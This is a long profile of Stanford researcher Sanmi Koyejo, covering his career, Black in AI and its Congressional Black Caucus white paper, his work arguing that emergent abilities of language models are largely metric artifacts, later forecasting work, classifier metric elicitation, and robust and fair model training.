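# Sanmi Koyejo: career, research and public positions on trustworthy AI

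## Koyejo's career and leadership of Black in AI

Sanmi (Oluwasanmi) Koyejo is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how to tell whether AI systems deserve trust. He leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR), a lab that works on AI evaluation, accountability and privacy, and he is president of Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field. Many people outside those circles know him for a 2023 paper in which Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden "emergent abilities" of language models come largely from the choice of metric.

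The work matters because many decisions now depend on test scores. Developers test a model before release, but the results may be a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular clinic or classroom. In TIME's profile *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026), Koyejo said that a hospital, a school district or a regulator should be able to ask whether an evaluation means anything in its own setting "and get an answer with an error bar."

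Four terms recur in his research. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a score, such as the share of exactly correct answers. Robustness is how well a system keeps working despite faults, attacks, or differences between the data it receives in use and the data it was developed on.

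### From electrical engineering to AI evaluation

Koyejo graduated from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) in 2005 and received his doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Texas at Austin in 2013, under Joydeep Ghosh. His thesis developed a way to fit statistical models that must obey known constraints, and applied it to learning several related prediction tasks at once. He then did postdoctoral work on brain imaging with the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack. He remained interested in the subject, and in an interview with NJIT he described tools his lab was building to estimate how brain regions connect to one another and how those connections relate to behavior and brain disorders.

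His first faculty post was at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where he remains an adjunct associate professor. He also held research posts at Google Brain and Google DeepMind. Koyejo does not date the Google work in his biographies, and the two names may refer to a single job, since Google merged the groups in 2023. He was at Stanford by 2023, the year of the paper on emergent abilities, and is an assistant professor there.

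The lab's emphasis seems to have changed. In February 2024, Koyejo's author biography in a policy paper gave STAIR's aim as the principles and practice of trustworthy machine learning, with a focus on neuroscience and healthcare. By July 2026, he put "measurement-theoretic foundations" first on his Stanford home page, meaning a theory of what a test score can and cannot stand for, and listed healthcare and brain imaging as applications. He has also helped write several policy briefs and a textbook on measuring AI.

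Koyejo lists many honors in *Bio*, a page of biographies for different audiences. The most prominent is the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), which the US government gives to researchers near the start of their careers. It is missing from his February 2024 list, so he probably received it later. He has also received a Sloan Research Fellowship, the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, the Skip Ellis Early Career Award, and outstanding-paper awards at the conferences NeurIPS (machine learning) and ACL (language processing). In August 2026 TIME put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He sits on the boards of the Association for Health, Learning, and Inference, which covers machine learning in medicine, and the foundation that runs NeurIPS.

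Koyejo also writes that his work has been used to brief Congress, has influenced the White House's 2024 *Economic Report of the President*, and has improved the reliability of diagnosis in healthcare systems. The first two claims are specific enough to check. He names no hospital and gives no figure for the third, so it is best read as a statement of his aims until someone supplies these details.

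Part of his current funding comes from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, through its program on the science of trustworthy AI. The grant supports work on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Sanmi Koyejo*, the project extends these formulas to include choices developers make during the first and largest stage of training: the mix of data, the number of examples the model processes at each step, and the use of synthetic data. The project aims to predict safety as well as performance.

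### Virtue AI, Meta and industry money

Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI with Bo Li and Dawn Song, both specialists in AI security. The company's security products for businesses include automated red teaming (software that attacks a customer's AI system to find its weak points), guardrails that check a system while it runs, and tools for AI governance.

On June 25, 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) first reported that Meta was hiring these three founders and other team members into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive there, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, which had lost a substantial part of its staff the previous fall. Meta did not disclose the terms. Axios treated the deal as a team hire rather than an acquisition, and the Chinese trade outlet 雷峰网's *为什么是 Virtue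 AI？* (2026) reported that Meta was not the only firm to have expressed interest in an acquisition.

On October 2, a little over three months after hiring them, Meta was letting go of the employees it had recruited from Virtue AI, its spokesman Andy Stone confirmed. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Stone attributed the decision to clashing work styles and said Meta's lab remained focused on safety. This is only the employer's account. A day later, 전 (2026) named Koyejo among the June hires in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, an article for the South Korean site iNews24, but did not list who had left. Koyejo was presumably among them. He seems to have kept his university post throughout, as TIME still described him as the director of STAIR in August.

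The episode bears on how to read his research, because Koyejo studies the testing of AI systems and has had financial ties to companies that make them. In his biography for industry readers, he discloses "research funding and recognition" from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, without saying which company gave which, or how much. Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency. His biographies for academics and policymakers mention neither the company money nor Virtue AI, so a legislator who read only the policy version would not learn of these ties. A short biography is not a conflict-of-interest statement, however, and such ties are common among senior researchers in the field. None of this shows that the money has influenced any of his results, and some of his best-known work conflicts with the industry's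 interest in impressive scores.

### Black in AI

At the 2016 NeurIPS conference in Barcelona, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru counted six Black people among 5,500 attendees, including herself. Researchers present their work and find jobs at conferences, so being absent can affect their careers. Gebru raised the problem with Rediet Abebe, also a computer scientist, and the two founded Black in AI as a membership organization in 2017. It completed its registration as a US nonprofit in 2018.

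Koyejo is better described as a founding member of Black in AI than as its founder. An NJIT article uses both descriptions, introducing him as "founder and president" and later asking him about being a "founding member", but Black in AI names two co-founders, Gebru and Abebe. This fits Koyejo's recollection in the interview that around 2016 "a few of us came together" who had each been the only Black person they knew in the field. By August 2026 he had been president for five years, so his term began in about 2021.

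His case for the organization is partly about the technology. He said in the same interview that some tools worked worse for certain groups because nobody building them had the experience to foresee the problem. The claim is plausible but hard to test. A more varied team may notice a fault sooner, but it still needs data that expose the fault and the authority to delay a product. The career argument is stronger, because young researchers often miss conferences when they can't afford the trip.

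Black in AI has spent much of its money on helping people attend major conferences, granting more than $2 million to over 400 people, or roughly $5,000 each. Koyejo put its membership at about 5,000 people in many countries. These figures don't show how many of these people stayed in research or would have dropped out without help. Koyejo's evidence on this is anecdotal. Members have told him that they would not be in the field if they had not joined early on. The organization acknowledges that it does not always have official attendance figures.

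Koyejo is board chair and president, while Gelyn Watkins runs the organization day to day as chief executive. By July 2026 the other directors were the roboticist Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had earlier led the White House science office, and Natalye Paquin. The only change the organization dates to this period is the departure of Afua Bruce, who was board secretary from 2023 to 2026. The organization has grown beyond a workshop at a single conference, and its staff now includes a policy lead, Chinasa T. Okolo, and people based in Brazil, France and Morocco.

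### The white paper for the Congressional Black Caucus

The organization's best-documented policy work is a February 2024 white paper for the Congressional Black Caucus, the group of Black members of the US Congress. Ten authors from Stanford and Black in AI wrote it, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published it. The anthropologist Nina Dewi Toft Djanegara is the first author and Koyejo the ninth. Watkins is also a co-author.

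In *Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* (2024), Djanegara, Zhang and colleagues reviewed existing research on generative AI, healthcare and education. In each area, they found ways AI could narrow racial gaps and ways it could widen them. They deliberately left out policing and surveillance, which other researchers had covered at length.

Their strongest example comes from healthcare, where Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had examined in 2019 a risk tool that insurers widely used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its designers had removed race from the inputs but used the past cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients, so a Black patient who was sicker than a white one could receive the same risk score. If the designers had used the number and severity of chronic illnesses instead, the tool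 would have flagged more than twice as many Black patients for early help. In technical work on benchmarks, Koyejo looks for the same kind of error, a poor choice of what to measure.

Djanegara and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of AI medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Developers had evaluated 97 percent of them only on past records, and had tested many at just a few sites. Good results from such tests may not carry over to other groups of patients.

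The evidence on generative AI is more mixed. In one study, an AI tool improved customer-support agents' performance by 14 percent on average, and by more than 30 percent for the least experienced, which suggests that the technology could help workers who have had little access to training. But Black Americans hold a larger share of jobs that are easy to automate, such as truck driving and office work, and a small share of jobs in the industry that stands to profit. In 2018, they made up 2.5 percent of Google's workforce. The paper describes a similar tension for artists, since image generators lower the cost of making art but can also copy a Black artist's style without permission or payment.

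The education chapter focuses more on possible harms than on measured ones. Software that predicts which students will struggle could get them help early, but it could also lead teachers to give up on them, since the predictions draw on records from a system that has treated students unequally. The chapter does include some reported failures, such as exam software that locked students out because its facial recognition worked less well on darker skin.

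The paper is a sound briefing but makes few recommendations and gives little guidance on legislation. It describes itself as an educational document and leaves the choice of rules to legislators. It does urge the caucus to develop its own AI strategy, and it calls for regulation to keep cost-cutting in healthcare from harming Black patients. It also argues that AI should assist human judgment and never replace it. Much of the rest consists of questions for Congress, such as how often regulators should re-evaluate medical software and which agency should oversee it.

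Koyejo was more pointed in an interview about it that July, telling the institute's news site that most of the discussion in Congress had been about national security, whereas "AI affects people now." He also worried that people see AI as something magical handed down from above, and so do not feel entitled to object to it.

The introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI's Impact on Black Americans* (2024), the article that carries this interview, refers to studies that "point to a loan rejection likelihood of 80%" for Black Americans when lenders use AI systems. The news writer, not Koyejo, wrote that introduction, and the figure does not appear in the white paper. On lending, Djanegara and colleagues report only that an AI-based mortgage system charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher rates than it charged white borrowers for the same loans.

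The probable origin is an August 2021 investigation by Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner at The Markup, a news organization that covers technology. They analyzed more than two million conventional mortgage applications from 2019. According to Marketplace (2021), they found that lenders were 80 percent *more likely* to reject Black applicants than financially comparable white ones. If lenders reject 10 of every 100 white applicants, this means they reject 18 of every 100 comparable Black applicants, not 80.

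Figures for a single lender support the same point. The HAI article also mentions a lawsuit alleging that Navy Federal, the largest US credit union, denied loans to 52 percent of Black borrowers and 23 percent of white ones. A CNN analysis, quoted in a U.S. Senate letter to federal regulators, found similar rates. In 2022, Navy Federal approved 48.5 percent of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 77.1 percent of white applicants. It turned away about half of its Black applicants, even though CNN found wider racial gaps there than at other lenders.

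The reference to AI systems is also shaky. Martinez and Kirchner studied lenders' final decisions, which both people and software influenced, and Martinez called biased algorithms one cause of the gap among others. Economists also dispute how much of the gap reflects discrimination. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2021) used data that included recommendations from the government's automated underwriting systems, which do not take race into account. Those systems recommended approval less often for minority applicants, and controlling for both their recommendations and observable risk factors removed most of the difference in rejections. The white paper's broader concern still stands, because a lender can treat applicants with the same finances alike and still turn away more Black families if earlier discrimination left them with less wealth or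 weaker credit. But the finding does mean that the 80 percent figure, in either form, should not be cited as a measure of what algorithms do.

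## Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

Koyejo's best-known paper is also about choosing what to measure, in this case to track how language models improve as developers make them larger. A larger model has more parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and usually takes more computation to train. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as models grow, so researchers can estimate the loss of a larger model in advance, but scores on particular tasks often seemed not to follow such a curve.

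### The claim in 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, scores stayed close to zero and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did far better.

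In one of their cases, such a pattern misled GPT-3's developers. The model failed a test of word meaning even at 175 billion parameters, and they suspected a flaw in its design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a redesign to fix that flaw. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from small models, and that risks might appear in the same way.

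They had already considered whether the metric made the gains look sudden. A score that gives credit only for an exact match can hide gradual progress, and on six tasks they found that loss was improving in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they judged this explanation incomplete, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

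### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this suspicion into a predictive theory in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Schaeffer, then a graduate student, conceived the project and ran the experiments, and Koyejo supervised. Their target was narrower than Wei and colleagues' definition. They disputed that the change in abilities between small and large models is sharp and unpredictable, but did not dispute that large models can do things small ones can't.

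A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that its loss per token falls smoothly as it grows. The probability *p* that a given token is right equals *e* raised to the power of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. Now give the model a task whose answer is *L* tokens long, and award a point only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a point is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens:

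| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the top row to the bottom, the model goes from two mistakes per answer to one mistake in every ten answers, and its share of perfect answers rises from 11 to 90 percent. The curve for perfect answers is also smooth, but it stays close to zero for a long stretch before it climbs. Developers release only a few sizes of each model, so if the steep part falls between two sizes, the chart shows a jump.

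The paper acknowledges that errors in real answers are not independent, and uses the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Multiple-choice tests distort progress in a different way. The usual metric gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and nothing otherwise. On a two-option question, a model that raises the probability of the correct option from 0.10 to 0.49 still scores zero, but a further rise to 0.51 earns the point. This extends the argument to the classification tasks that Wei and colleagues had thought it could not cover.

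Small test sets make the effect worse. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand tries, so it will score exactly zero on a 100-item test nine times out of ten. It will then seem to lack an ability that it has to a small degree.

### Three tests of the theory

The first test used four models from the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When scored by exact accuracy, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then counted how many tokens in the same outputs had to be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. The researchers also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell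 with answer length at roughly the rate that *p*^*L* predicts.

This is their strongest evidence, because the models' answers stayed fixed while the metric changed. It covers two arithmetic tasks and one model family.

For the second test, they used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They looked for emergence with a statistic that divides the total change in a score by the typical change between neighboring model sizes, so it is high when most of the gain comes in a single jump. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand.

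That percentage would be more informative if we knew what share of all tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. Koyejo and his coauthors reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other metrics did not show the jump. They also rescored LaMDA on tasks where it had seemed to leap, using the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

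The paper also warns that with some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a few combinations may appear to show emergent abilities by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to hold.

In the third test, they tried to create jumps in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any. One group of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared. They got similar results by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments show that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

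### Reception and objections

The NeurIPS conference gave Schaeffer and colleagues an outstanding-paper award in 2023. The team sometimes made stronger claims in public than in the paper. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming", and the article's writer concluded that people need not worry about stumbling onto it. Koyejo was more measured in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

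In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and that others may be real. They say the paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They could not query several of the models in question, including PaLM, because the developers kept them private. They also concede that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that human judgment might have a threshold.

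Wei defended the earlier findings, Quanta Magazine reported, by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact accuracy, but someone who knew how *p* would grow could still predict when fully correct answers would appear.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in the same article that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) develops the objection. Researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, and some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smooth metric. This seems to be the most serious criticism for safety, because a developer deciding whether to train a larger model gets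 little help from a curve drawn afterward.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a different challenge through an experiment in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and compared the models' scores with their training loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of math word problems, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

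Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat and then rose. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain that a model can improve this score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers. On a four-option item, a model that knows nothing and gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better). The models did no better than this before the threshold, so their early gains did not reflect knowledge of the answers. LaMDA's smooth curves in the 2023 paper may be misleading for the same reason.

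The result has limits. The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to these models, since loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. Du and colleagues did not rescore the math problems. They also found that performance began to improve late and then rose gradually, not all at once. Even so, the result undermines the idea that a continuous metric will always reveal early progress, because a forecaster would have had nothing to extrapolate before the threshold.

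### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Koyejo's group took up the problem of prediction in a follow-up with researchers elsewhere, including EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, asked why loss is easy to forecast when test scores are not. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each item, they measured how closely the score tracked the computation spent on training, and followed this correlation through every step that turns a model's raw output into a grade. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, it went as follows:

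1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, the quantity behind the loss. For about 90 percent of items, its correlation with computation was above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.
2. Researchers convert this to an ordinary probability. The order of the models stays the same, so a correlation based on rank does not change.
3. They divide by the total probability of all the listed options, so that the options add up to one. Now only about 40 percent of items passed the 0.75 mark.
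4. They award a point if the correct option has the largest share. The correlation weakened again.

Most of the damage occurs at the third step, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose the model gives the correct option on a four-option item a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has the entire remaining 0.6.

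These shifts do not cancel out over many items, because moving probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them can overtake the correct one. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each item. Schaeffer and colleagues were somewhat hopeful because right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as models grow. But for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the team left open whether anyone could fit usable trends.

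The follow-up also qualifies the 2023 paper by showing that performance can change smoothly with scale and still be hard to forecast. In the 2023 paper, switching to the Brier score removed the sudden jumps in LaMDA's performance. The same score did not restore predictability in the follow-up, because it too depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answer options.

The follow-up paper cites the White House's 2024 *Economic Report of the President* to show that governments want such forecasts. This citation doesn't support Koyejo's statement that his work influenced the report. The White House published the report in March 2024, and the follow-up appeared in June, so any influence must have come from earlier work, most plausibly the 2023 paper.

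### Forecasting since 2025

The group has since tried to make forecasts itself. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) moved from multiple choice to problems where the model must write out a solution. They tested Pythia, a family of openly available models, on 128 grade-school math problems and 128 competition math problems, from the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH respectively. They measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

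They fitted three formulas. The simplest predicts the negative logarithm of the success rate from training computation *C*, as *E* + *B*/*C*^*α*. As computation grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving *E*. With 10,000 attempts per problem, *E* was close to zero on GSM8K but about 0.45 on MATH, so the fitted curve for MATH never rises above a 64 percent success rate. The second formula separates computation into model size and amount of training text. The third uses the probability a model assigns to a worked solution supplied with the benchmark.

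To test the formulas, the researchers held out the largest model and predicted its results from models that used less computation. On GSM8K, the computation formula gave useful forecasts only when it included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation, or about a thirtieth for 10,000 attempts. The third formula's constants stabilized much earlier, with models that used as little as 1/100,000 of the target's computation. Its predictions were not clearly better, though, and on MATH its exponent was stable over only about a hundredfold range of computation.

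These are the kind of forecasts the critics asked for, although the answer was already known. They are also modest, because they cover a single model family and the target took only about as much computation as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 in which Wei and colleagues had seen arithmetic emerge.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which Schaeffer and Koyejo co-authored, aims to reduce the resources needed for forecasting. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. In its data, ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. A model's estimated ability and the items' known difficulties can then be used to calculate its expected score on any set of calibrated items, including ones it has never attempted.

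They had results for 6,612 snapshots of models in training, on 37,682 items from ten benchmarks. They used smaller models to predict which of two mixes of training data would give the better one-billion-parameter model. After calibrating the items on five of the 25 mixes, they needed only 50 items per benchmark for the rest. Their method matched the best conventional one on three benchmarks and beat it on four. On the other three it found no useful trend, because the items were so alike in difficulty that they barely separated strong models from weak ones.

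The method needs test items that earlier models have already answered. It can therefore reduce the resources needed to track a known ability, but it gives no warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for. Those abilities were much of the original worry about emergence.

Other researchers are less optimistic about forecasting in general. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed data from two earlier projects, one of which also supplied the models for Truong and colleagues. They usually found no predictable relationship between loss and performance on a task. When they did find one, changing the experimental setup could remove it. They say, however, that better measurement may solve the problem.

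Evidence is also growing that some jumps are real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during a single training run.

Luck may partly explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models of the same design from different random starting points. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models clustered into successes and failures instead of spreading evenly between the two. The clusters remained under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in the answer, so they were not caused by a hard cutoff in scoring. A single bad token still spoils the score under that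 metric, however, so it may still distort the results in other ways. On this account, a larger model has a better chance of acquiring the ability, and the average over many training runs can rise smoothly while each run either succeeds or fails, so a company that trains only one model at its largest size cannot rely on the average.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links abrupt gains in ability to a model learning where in the text to look for the information a task requires. The evidence comes from Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten starting points.

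If an ability depends on such a mechanism, researchers might watch for the mechanism instead of the score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with 30 identically configured small models. The timing of one internal component's formation predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained a pattern-copying ability. The component typically formed with about 15 percent of training still to go before the ability appeared. So a change can be abrupt and still predictable. The method works only when researchers already know an ability's internal precursor, and Howe has tested it only on small models.

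## Research on fairness and robustness

The choice of metric affects how a model's progress looks on a chart. It also helps determine which cases are flagged by a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. A cancer screen designed to miss fewer tumors, for example, will raise more false alarms in healthy patients. Koyejo was studying this trade-off nearly a decade before the paper on emergent abilities.

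### Which errors should a classifier avoid?

Many classifiers estimate the probability that a case is positive, such as the chance that a patient has cancer, and flag every case above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure when positive cases are rare. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a classifier that flags nobody is 99 percent accurate.

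In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a broad family of metrics for classifiers. Each metric is a ratio of two weighted sums of the same four quantities, which for a medical test are ill patients flagged (true positives), healthy patients flagged (false positives), healthy patients not flagged (true negatives) and ill patients missed (false negatives). They proved that the best classifier for any of these metrics compares the probability that a patient is ill with a single cutoff, which depends on the metric.

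F1 is a common metric for rare events. For a classifier that flags patients who may be ill, it equals twice the true positives, divided by the number of ill patients plus the number flagged. The best threshold is half the best achievable F1, so if the best achievable F1 is 0.60, the classifier should flag everyone with at least a 0.30 chance of being ill. This is because flagging one more patient, whose chance of illness is *p*, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so *p* must be more than half of it.

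Other metrics lead to very different behavior. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and a classifier maximizes it by flagging only the most certain cases. Recall is the share of ill patients the classifier flags, which it maximizes by flagging everyone.

Developers don't know the best achievable F1 in advance. Koyejo and his coauthors therefore split the data in two, estimated probabilities on one part and tested thresholds on the other. They proved that with enough data this method's score approaches the best possible score, as long as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones.

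A classifier can maximize a metric and still be useless. In *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure*, Lipton and colleagues (2014) also derived the rule that the optimal threshold is half the maximum F1, and showed that a classifier with no information maximizes F1 by labeling every case positive. If 1 percent of patients are ill, flagging every patient gives an F1 of about 0.02, while flagging none gives zero.

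### Asking people what they value

These results help a developer who already has a metric, but a doctor may be unable to put numbers on the harm of each error. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) proposed asking her which of two classifiers she prefers, because people often give inaccurate absolute scores. They called this metric elicitation.

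In the simplest version, the person values a classifier by a weighted sum, such as 0.2 times its true negatives plus 0.8 times its true positives. The best threshold for this metric is 0.2, the weight on true negatives, so finding the person's preferred threshold also reveals the weights. The search goes as follows:

1. Take five evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, and build a classifier for each.
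2. Ask the person to compare each classifier with its neighbor, which takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range around the preferred classifier, and repeat.

Five rounds, or 20 questions, narrow the range to about 0.03. Halving it again takes four more questions, and Hiranandani and his coauthors proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The method assumes that the person has a stable metric of the right form and answers wrongly only when two classifiers are nearly equal by that metric. It also assumes that only the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions matter. But people may tire or change their minds, and a doctor may also care how advanced the missed tumors were.

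Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the idea to fairness between groups. They assumed that people weigh the cost of errors against the cost of gaps between groups:

total cost = (1 − *λ*) × cost of errors + *λ* × cost of gaps

*λ* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the person cares more about gaps between groups. The person first compares classifiers that have the same error rates in every group, so their choices depend only on how serious they consider the errors. The procedure then introduces differences between groups to find the weight the person gives each kind of gap, and finally searches for *λ*.

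Suppose classifier A has an error cost of 10 and a gap cost of 8, while B has an error cost of 12 and a gap cost of 2. The two are equally good when *λ* is 0.25, so someone who chooses B must have a higher *λ*.

The fairness version needs many more answers. By the paper's formula, two categories and two groups would take more than 500 comparisons at the precision used in its simulations, although lower precision would take fewer. It also requires known groups that do not overlap, and it cannot detect unfairness to an individual that leaves the group's error rates unchanged. In both papers, the researchers tested the method on simulated preferences, which satisfy its assumptions by design.

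*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reported the first trial of metric elicitation with real people. Ten people aged 25 to 28 compared cancer classifiers, using the basic version of the method, which does not include fairness. The metric recovered for each person agreed with 73 to 100 percent of 15 further choices that person made.

This result is encouraging but hard to interpret without another method to compare it with. All ten participants considered missed cancers worse than false alarms, so a simple rule that always picked the classifier with fewer missed cancers might also have predicted many of their choices. The participants' disagreement is the more interesting result. The recovered weight for a missed cancer ranged from about 2 to 31 times the weight for a false alarm. Metric elicitation can measure such a disagreement, but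 someone still has to decide whose weights to use.

### Faulty machines and unfamiliar hospitals

A well-chosen metric is of little use if training goes wrong. Developers often divide training among many machines, called workers. Each worker computes an update to the model's parameters from its share of the data, and a central server averages the updates. One broken or malicious worker can spoil the average. Many defenses rely on finding updates that agree with one another, so they fail if most of the workers are faulty.

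Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, instead treated every update as suspect. At each step of training, the server does the following:

1. It measures the current model's loss on a small sample of trusted data.
2. It tries out each worker's update separately and measures the loss again.
3. It scores the update by how much the loss fell, minus a penalty for the size of the update.
4. It ranks the updates, discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring ones and averages the rest.

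A harmful update may look similar to the others but will usually fail to reduce the loss. The method can therefore tolerate any number of faulty workers, as long as at least one worker functions correctly and the server discards at least as many updates as there are faulty workers. Xie and his coauthors proved that training under these conditions converges as fast as it would without faults.

The trusted sample can be small, but the guarantee requires it to resemble the data the model is meant to learn from and to be out of the attackers' reach. Zeno also worked in experiments where workers held different data. However, if the server's sample included few patients from a minority group, Zeno could give low scores to honest updates that mainly helped that group.

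A model that is fair after training can also become unfair later because of distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it is used on. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. Koyejo joined the project while at Google Research.

A model for diagnosing skin disease may work equally well for men and women at one hospital but not at another, perhaps because the second hospital has older patients, a higher rate of the disease, or different cameras. Rebalancing the training data by age could correct for the age difference but not for the cameras. Schrouff and colleagues mapped the possible causes and used statistical tests to narrow them down. One such test could match patients by age and diagnosis, then check whether the images still differ between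 hospitals. If they do, age and diagnosis cannot explain the whole difference.

"Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings", a 2022 paper Koyejo co-wrote, examines distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In two medical applications, it reports cases where these shifts were more complex than researchers often assume. A hospital therefore can't count on a correction designed for one kind of shift, or assume that a model found to be fair elsewhere will be fair for its own patients.

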